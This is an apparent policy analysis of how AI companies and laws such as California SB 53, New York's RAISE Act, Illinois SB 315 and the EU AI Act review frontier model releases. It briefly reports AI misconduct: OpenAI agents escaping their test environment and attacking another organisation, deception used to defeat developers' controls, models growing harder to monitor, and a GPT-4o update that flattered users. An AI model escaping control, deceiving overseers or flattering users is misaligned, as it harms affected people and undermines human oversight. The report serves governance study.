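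Bonta's office calls the attack one of at least 80 incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that this number comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state of cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing, and does not refer to 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a large number of people. Neither claim depends on a capability threshold or on whether OpenAI released the models, so both can cover research that a release review would miss.

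The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to a consumer separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company operates. Such an order could matter most, because it could give someone outside OpenAI power over how the company tests its models.

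OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

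OpenAI's account supports part of the state's case. The company admitted that it missed early warnings and did not monitor the tests, and it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". The account is more helpful to OpenAI on whether anyone could have foreseen the escape, because the company had checked the test environment and did not know about the flaws the agents used to get out. Similar accidents at other companies may help OpenAI argue that it followed normal industry practice, but they do not show that the practice was safe. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

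## How are reviews that run beside the release process skipped or overruled?

A court can order changes only after something has gone wrong. Before a launch, the main check on most AI systems is the company's own review. That review usually runs beside the release process, so the company can release the product without it.

Staff may never ask for a review that runs beside the release process, or reviewers may get too little time. Leaders may hear a warning and launch anyway. The company may also publish its evidence only after launch, too late for outsiders to influence the decision.

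In the formula for reach, skipping a review lowers t, the chance of a timely review, and overruling one lowers c, the chance that the review changes the outcome. Rushed testing also lowers c, because reviewers who find nothing have no reason to ask for changes. Late publication makes the other failures harder to detect, though it does not enter the formula directly.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds. Any model that met a threshold was to be reviewed by the board before its first release or its use in a product. Staff documented for the board how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product. By late 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

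In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on the public in India through its Bing search engine without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based the investigation, published in April 2026, on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

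Microsoft's account changed. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used Bing's chatbot months before its troubling conversations made news in the United States. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on "earlier models". Its spokesman Frank Shaw later told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft has since confirmed that they did, according to Madhyamam. Companies rarely make false confirmations of this kind, so the use of GPT-4 is well established. Microsoft's confirmation, as reported by Madhyamam, does not cover the missing approval.

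It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against it, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from less senior staff, or if leaders heard about a proposal but not about the test itself. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode as "kind of completely ignored".

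Microsoft had both the model and the search engine, so it could start the test without anyone else's help. The board could examine only what someone brought to it. Calling it a test may also have made approval seem less necessary, even though the people using Bing were members of the public. OpenAI later described the opposite order for its own products, with a small group of users trying a new model only after it passes safety checks.

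The test was probably not a high-risk release as defined here. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards, and GPT-4 was much weaker than those models. The case is therefore evidence that a large company can bypass a review it helped design, but not that it would do so with a model it considered dangerous.

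### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3, a new reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

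The sources also complained that OpenAI had promised to test how dangerous its models could become after fine-tuning for a harmful purpose, such as making biological weapons, but had done so only with older, weaker models. Such tests are slow because they need special datasets, more training and outside experts. They also said that OpenAI sometimes tested a checkpoint, an unfinished version of a model, and then released a later version.

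OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair".

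The reply is partly persuasive, because a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and comparing six months with a few days therefore exaggerates the loss. But automation does little to speed up laboratory studies or trials that measure how much a model helps novices. It also cannot fully replace people who look for weaknesses nobody has thought of.

The testing of GPT-5.3-Codex gives a rough idea of how likely testers are to miss jailbreaks when a deadline is short. Testers needed an average of 229 hours to find each of the six universal jailbreaks. If discoveries came at random at that rate, testers who stopped after 100 hours would have had about a 65% chance of finding none. After 400 hours, the chance would still have been 17%.

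METR, which tested o3 before release, publicly supported the complaint about time. It wrote that it had done the work "in a relatively short time" with simple software around the model, and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the model (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). METR was describing its own access as an outside tester, so its account can't confirm how long OpenAI's own staff had. The UK's AI Security Institute later made a similar complaint about GPT-6 Astra.

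A few days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a framework that made quick automated tests the normal way to test models, because it was releasing them more often. The framework sets no minimum testing period. Obsolete reports that Steven Adler welcomed the update overall but criticised OpenAI for quietly dropping its earlier promise to test fine-tuned versions. The new text mentions fine-tuning mainly as something to try when outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model themselves, such as when OpenAI releases the weights.

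### The GPT-4o update

Reviewers can be overruled even when they have enough time. According to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft launched Bing Chat that February anyway, and users soon found that it gave insulting, sulky and dishonest replies (Business Today, 2023). Microsoft then limited the chatbot's responses. Microsoft's paper for the UK summit lists a cap on conversation length among its measures for managing the product's risks.

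On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI overrode doubts among its own testers and released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update got through review.

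Automated tests of the update's behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some experts who talked to the model reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the fault as sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

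OpenAI's managers went with favourable figures over a vague sense of unease. The company later described this as "the wrong call".

The user trial was also poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial measured success partly by the same kind of rating. A model trained to please people will tend to do well on such a test, so the good result added little to what OpenAI already knew. Training may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an OpenAI model designer who wrote that the update had launched with a system message (the standing instructions given to a model) that had unintended effects on the model's behaviour.

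By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system message that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about a day. OpenAI could reverse its mistake quickly because it ran the model on its own servers, whereas it could not have withdrawn a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

No capability threshold would have caught the update. OpenAI's framework covers an incremental update only if the model's abilities increase unexpectedly, and this one mainly changed how the model treated people. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to decide whether to launch.

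OpenAI promised to start formally treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was an indirect measure or testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It said it was doing this mainly because its process for reviewing behaviour had been less rigorous than its process for the dangers it already tracked, and because people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It also planned to let some volunteers try models early and to announce even subtle updates.

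The new rule makes it harder to dismiss a tester who can't put a number on a concern. But OpenAI's leaders still decide whether the concern is serious enough. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra but withdrew it because of safety staff's findings about honesty. The rule should produce decisions like this, though OpenAI has not publicly connected the withdrawal to the rule.

### Safety reports after launch

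Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and published one 22 days later, on 16 April. According to Obsolete, many people considered the model the most capable on the market during that time. Fortune had reported that Google broke promises it made to the White House and at a 2024 summit in Seoul by not publishing a safety report.

Google said the first release was experimental. A company executive told TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. If so, the review may have been on time and only the document late. But anyone could use the experimental version, so the label did not reduce the public's exposure much. When the card appeared, outside experts complained that it was too sparse to show whether Google was keeping its commitments.

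According to Obsolete, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing a safety report that described it as a frontier model. In April 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

Publishing a safety report after launch removes a deadline that can help reviewers. If a company must publish its evidence on launch day, a weak test result will embarrass it when attention is greatest, and staff can cite that risk when asking for more time. Three weeks later, customers have already adopted the model and journalists are often covering other stories. In the declaration model described earlier, delay lowers both the chance of exposure and the loss that follows. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits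 it to publishing details of its assessments when a model launches.

### Who can stop a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI has written down who decides what in more detail than many of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, still urged Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority. The table summarises who decides what under OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company's newer governance document still cites for deployment decisions.

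| Who | Powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Decides unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model; approves descriptions of how severe harm could occur; assesses capabilities and safeguards; recommends what to do | Leadership can reject its advice or act without it |
| Chief executive, or a person the chief executive names | Makes the final decision to launch; accepts any remaining risk; chooses the group's members and chair | The board can reverse the decision |
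| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Reviews decisions; can demand reports and information | Depends on learning about a problem in time |

The advisory group has more influence over the start of a review than over its end. If staff disagree about whether a new product needs a review, the group decides, which helps prevent omissions like the one in India. It can also handle urgent dangers on a fast track. But its members serve one-year terms and leadership chooses whether to reappoint them, so a member who often objects to launches could lose their place within a year. OpenAI's framework does not name the members, although a spokesperson told Obsolete in 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, a long-serving employee, was leading the group.

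The group also depends on other staff for its evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which evaluated severe risks, and moved senior members elsewhere. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each area of risk reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026)). The team had already lost two heads in less than a year, and by April 2025 OpenAI had spread its work across several groups. Reorganisation can make it harder for staff to know who is responsible for an objection, even if it does not weaken testing.

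In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended removing leadership's power to override OpenAI's advisory group. A veto would let the group block a release. But leaders who expected vetoes might appoint more compliant members, and the group might hesitate to raise a doubt that would automatically stop a launch. The change would therefore do little unless OpenAI also protected members from removal. A month later, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework, which gave it an opportunity to reconsider these powers.

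The board's committee is more independent than the advisory group. Altman left it in 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The Decoder reported that OpenAI announced at the time that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The 2025 framework is less explicit and leaves reversals to the board. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and oversees safety across the business. The foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has joined the committee.

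Even a strong board can reverse only the decisions it hears about. McCauley learned of the India test by chance. The New Yorker's investigation also describes a dispute from late 2022, recounted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, another board member, asked for the documents and reportedly found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. If the account is accurate, the board learned this only because Toner asked.

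Releases can also happen too quickly for a separate review to catch them. OpenAI rolled out its GPT-4o update in two days. A committee that met every few weeks could have intervened only if staff had alerted it beforehand, which seems unlikely because the company had considered the update too minor to announce.

### Sorting cases by risk

In several of these cases, a release received lighter review because of how the company labeled it. Microsoft called its release a test, Google called its release experimental, and OpenAI described one update as subtle and one model as not at the frontier. Each label could at least be defended. Large companies need such labels because they change their products too often to examine every change closely. How closely a release is reviewed therefore depends heavily on who applies the label and whether anyone checks it.

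Microsoft sorts its AI projects mainly by use. Its internal standard requires teams to assess their systems' possible effects. Teams must send a project to the company's Sensitive Uses programme if it could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Specialists in the Office of Responsible AI then advise on safeguards and limits, and some cases go to senior leaders.

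According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the programme received more than 900 submissions between July 2019 and the end of 2023. About 300 came in 2023, and nearly 70% of those involved generative AI. The programme can lead Microsoft to turn down a customer. The company has publicly described refusing to supply facial recognition to a Californian police agency that wanted to use it in officers' cars and body cameras.

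The totals do not show how often that happens. Microsoft did not say how many of the 900 submitted projects it refused, changed or approved as planned, or estimate how many projects teams should have submitted but did not. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate any of the three parts of reach from these figures. A rise in submissions could mean that staff had become better at recognising sensitive projects, or that Microsoft was building far more AI products. Microsoft was also arranging for a team independent of the product's developers to test generative AI products that it classed as high-risk. These tests rely less on the developers' own judgement, but a high-risk product is tested only if someone first classifies it correctly.

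Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, planned to go much further in reducing human review. Internal documents reported by NPR in May 2025 described a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's product risk assessments. Previously, human reviewers had to approve changes before Meta released them. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements before launch.

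Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Human review would no longer be the default, and product teams would often classify the risk of their own projects and decide whether to ask for a review.

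Current and former employees objected. One former executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would create higher risks. A current employee thought the plan irresponsible because human reviewers contribute an understanding of how things can go wrong. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. In his experience, some self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. He accepted that automation could help streamline reviews but thought pushing it too far would make them worse.

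Automation could still increase reach if it freed reviewers to concentrate on dangerous cases. Suppose a company makes 1,000 product changes a year, 20 of them high-risk. If people rush through all 1,000, they might change the outcome for four of the 20, a reach of 20%. Now suppose software handles 900 and never changes the outcome of a high-risk case, while people review the other 100 and have time to change the outcome of half the high-risk cases they see.

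| High-risk changes sent to people | Outcomes changed, on average | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 7.5 | 37.5% |
| 8 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 6 of 20 | 3 | 15% |

In this example, automation helps only if the sorting sends more than eight of the 20 high-risk changes to people. The figure that attracted most attention at Meta, the share of routine cases that software handles, does not show whether the company would pass that test. Meta could check by having people review a random sample of the automated decisions and count the high-risk projects among them. The sample would have to be large, because if five of the 900 automated cases were high-risk, a sample of 100 would miss all five more than half the time.

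## Do laws based on computing power and company size control releases?

A company that classifies its own products by risk can choose a convenient category. Laws based on computing power and revenue give it less freedom to do this, because those numbers are hard to reinterpret. California, New York and Illinois have adopted such laws since September 2025, and the European Union has similar rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. All of them cover the largest developers, but none requires a regulator's approval before a release.

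### Triggers and duties

The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. By the time it launches a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary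 of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without human supervision, or loss of control over a model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Its final version, from March 2026, sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't include.

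Illinois added independent audits through Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). Its governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The House had passed the Senate's version by 110 votes to none, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments.

The EU's AI Act uses a lower compute threshold and has no minimum revenue. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers must address hazards including weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

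| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, or designation |
| Revenue, for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 | Duties in August 2025; enforcement on 2 August 2026 |
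| Publication | Framework; risk summaries by launch | Detailed framework; risk summaries by launch | Framework; risk summaries by launch | Summary of training data; safety reports go mainly to the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mitigation | As the developer's framework promises | As the framework promises | As the framework promises | A direct legal duty |
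| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The biggest difference is in the row on mitigation. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of their own policies. The state laws require a framework that covers certain subjects, such as capability thresholds and safeguards. They set no minimum standard for either, so a developer could comply with a lenient framework.

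Illinois's audits have a similar limit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework but need not judge whether the framework was strict enough. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, sees unredacted documents and reports any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Astra went from first warning to release in less than a month, so a yearly audit could also come long after a launch.

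### Can a regulator stop a launch?

The three state laws do not control releases, because none gives an official the power to examine a model and refuse permission to release it. The attorney general can sue for a fine after a violation.

New York and Illinois come closest to controlling releases. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a developer that has filed it can launch any model, however dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

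The EU's powers go further. The European Commission may ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to its *Article 93* page. A provider that refuses can be fined.

It is less clear whether the Commission could use these powers before a first launch. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) points out that the Commission's guidelines count a model's life from its main training run, which supports applying the powers before launch. But withdrawal and recall make sense only for a model already on the market, and lawyers could argue over whether restricting availability includes preventing it altogether. In any case, a provider does not need the Commission's approval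 to launch, so the Commission would have to learn of a danger and intervene in time.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if talks are not enough.

### Why training compute is a poor measure of danger

Training compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of hacking skill. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2028, which is not above the state threshold. The law would then stop covering new models with that level of skill, even though they would be just as dangerous.

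OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is the newer and better model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, published in September 2025, that OpenAI did this by using more reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. Epoch relied on estimates because OpenAI had not published the figures. It also expected GPT-6 to use more computation again, so the drop may have been temporary.

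In a hypothetical example, an older model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, nearly all in the first stage. A newer one takes 4 × 10²⁵ in the first stage and another 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, for a total of 8 × 10²⁵. The state laws count both stages but would cover only the older model, even if the newer one were much better at finding software flaws. The EU presumption would cover both.

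None of these thresholds counts the computation a model uses after release. A model can often solve harder problems if it works for longer, as Astra did in its attack on a browser, or if its user runs many copies at once. A customer with a large computing budget could therefore get more dangerous results from a model than its training compute suggests.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers, which can pass on much of the large model's skill at far lower cost. When a developer modifies an existing model, the state laws count the computation from the original training run toward the threshold. But a new model trained only on a large one's answers is not clearly a modification, so it could fall below the threshold even though its abilities came from a model far above it. The EU counts the computation used to generate training data, but that can still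 be much less than the computation used to train the large model.

The state laws also define a frontier developer by the computation it has itself used or intends to use. The duties would therefore probably not apply to a company that downloads another firm's frontier model and trains away its safeguards, because that company has used little computation of its own.

Changing the thresholds may be slow. Amendments to SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered, according to a California Legislature analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them.

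### The case for counting compute and revenue

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can apply before a model exists. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they can know before training whether a rule will cover a model. A capability test can only be run once a model exists, and the escapes at OpenAI showed that harm can occur during testing. SB 53 directs California's officials to favour definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

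A company also has less room to dispute a compute figure than a judgement about whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, but outsiders cannot easily check the figure. In an open letter, three civil society groups warn that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (described in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

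The thresholds also spare universities and most start-ups the cost of compliance. This is reasonable if the most dangerous models come from a few rich companies, as they mostly have so far. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) argues for a similar limit on federal rules, with requirements based on capability that would apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories.

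Revenue is the weaker of the two filters. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a huge model before it sold anything. Under SB 53, it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a framework or risk assessments. The law's fines apply only to large developers, and a company that first passed $500 million in revenue during 2026 would not count as large until 2027. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation might then be necessary.

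A compute threshold works best as a first filter, with capability tests used to decide which safeguards a model needs. METR's example framework, written to help developers meet the EU code of practice, combines compute measures with capability tests. It calls for light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each later stage of training, and before a developer gives a model new tools or opens it to more staff. Effective compute counts gains from more efficient methods as well as raw computation. Tracking compute can help screening catch more high-risk releases, but it doesn't make reviewers more willing to change those releases.

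### When a company's promises become law

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and allows it to be fined for breaking it. The developer can also be fined for making a materially false or misleading statement about following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Before 2026, a company that broke such a promise mainly risked damage to its reputation. These penalties made the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex a legal matter.

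The fines are small. Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure come to $1 million roughly every seven minutes. In the earlier model, declaring the large release costs $200 million, so a $1 million fine would not outweigh that cost even if exposure were certain. Lost customers, lawsuits and worried investors could outweigh it.

The EU's fines could matter more. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. If a delay would cost that company $200 million, staying silent would have a higher expected cost if the company saw more than about a 13% chance of receiving the maximum fine.

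Making promises enforceable can also discourage companies from making them. A developer that promises four weeks of outside testing before every launch breaks the law if it allows only three, while a promise to consult outsiders "where appropriate" is hard to break. Since SB 53 sets no minimum standard, a company's lawyers have good reason to prefer the vaguer promise, even if its safety staff intend to do the four weeks of testing.

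New York's demand for detail discourages vagueness, because a framework that is too vague might break the law. Illinois's auditors may also expose wording that nobody can check. Both laws take effect in 2027, so this has not yet been tested.

### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI uses separate documents for its legal duties and its wider safety policy. On 28 May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it calls its official framework under SB 53 and a summary of its framework under the EU code. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

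| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Depends on OpenAI's own criteria | Depends on legal definitions, including compute |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Hazards with tiers or thresholds | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control |
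| Response at the highest cyber level | A halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while remaining risk is unacceptable; no explicit halt in development |

The legal document is broader in some respects. It uses a much lower threshold for severe harm and covers loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also discusses harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI is still working out an approach.

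But its promises are less specific. The top cyber tier closely matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, yet the document assigns no particular safeguards to that tier. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek advice from external experts and will tailor its safeguards "as appropriate". A regulator would struggle to prove that the company had broken either commitment.

This fits the prediction that legal liability leads to vaguer promises, but it does not prove OpenAI had that motive. The company needed a document that met two sets of legal definitions, and EU enforcement was due to begin in August. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework.

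The separation may not protect OpenAI completely. SB 53 defines a framework as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits that definition too. The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whichever document contains them. A court would have to decide how far a company can choose which of its promises are enforceable.

### Evidence from the first year

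California's law has led to new documents and reports, but the public can see only some of them. The state keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risks confidential, and its first anonymised summary of reviewed incidents is not due until 1 January 2027. The 80 or more incidents cited in California's lawsuit came from OpenAI's own reports, which suggests officials are receiving information they would otherwise lack.

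SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to defeat its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it under the law could depend on the deception clause. In September, Lehane called for a duty to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security a model breaches during development or testing.

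There is little evidence that SB 53 itself has been enforced. The state's suit against OpenAI relies on other laws, and no public penalty has followed the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The audits would eventually have provided more evidence, but the final law omits them. New York and Illinois have no enforcement record yet.

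The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, soon after its powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after launch. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

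By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, according to Uuk. It asked how many had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions could lead to better safeguards, but they came after the incidents.

The Commission may eventually rely less on what companies tell it. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure environments to test advanced models itself and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this. Staffing could limit its work. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit overseeing these models as small and cites a recommendation to expand supervision to at least 160 staff by 2030.

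OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have publicly attributed any of the delays or cancellations described earlier to SB 53 or the AI Act. The laws may still have influenced their decisions. A developer that must publish its risk assessment by launch day has a reason to finish the assessment before launching, and perhaps to fix any problems it finds.

### Federal testing without a legal threshold

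In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. This request affected a launch more directly than the state laws are known to have done. The country had no mandatory national safety rules of the kind Lehane wanted at the time, and he was still urging Congress to pass them three months later.

Federal testing before release began as a voluntary arrangement. In 2024 the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major models before and after launch. Under these agreements, testers can warn a company but cannot block a release.

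OpenAI had strong reasons not to defy the White House's request. An intervention like this can reach a high-risk release within days, however much compute was used to train the model. But it depends on officials noticing the danger and choosing to act, and a different administration might allow the same model to be released.

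## Do rules based on how AI is used bring in the riskiest systems?

Compute and revenue thresholds cover large developers, regardless of how customers use their models. Use-based rules cover systems according to the decisions they affect, such as who gets a job interview, so even a simple model from a small company can need review. Four such rules are a New York City law on hiring software, the US government's rules for its own AI, Canada's rules for federal departments, and the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act.

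Most systems under these rules could not cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it. A biased hiring tool can deny many people a job, but it will not kill thousands. The records therefore cannot measure reach as defined earlier. They are useful because they show how hundreds of organisations classify their own systems, whereas only a few companies release frontier models.

| Rule | Who classifies | What brings a system in | What follows | Main ways out |
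|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer | Its output substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion | Yearly independent bias audit, public summary, notice to candidates | Giving the output no more weight than other factors |
| US federal high-impact AI | The agency | Its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight, appeals | A written finding that the use does not qualify; a pilot; a waiver |
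| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The department | Its score on a questionnaire | More review and approval at higher levels | Exclusions such as national security; a lower score for good safeguards |
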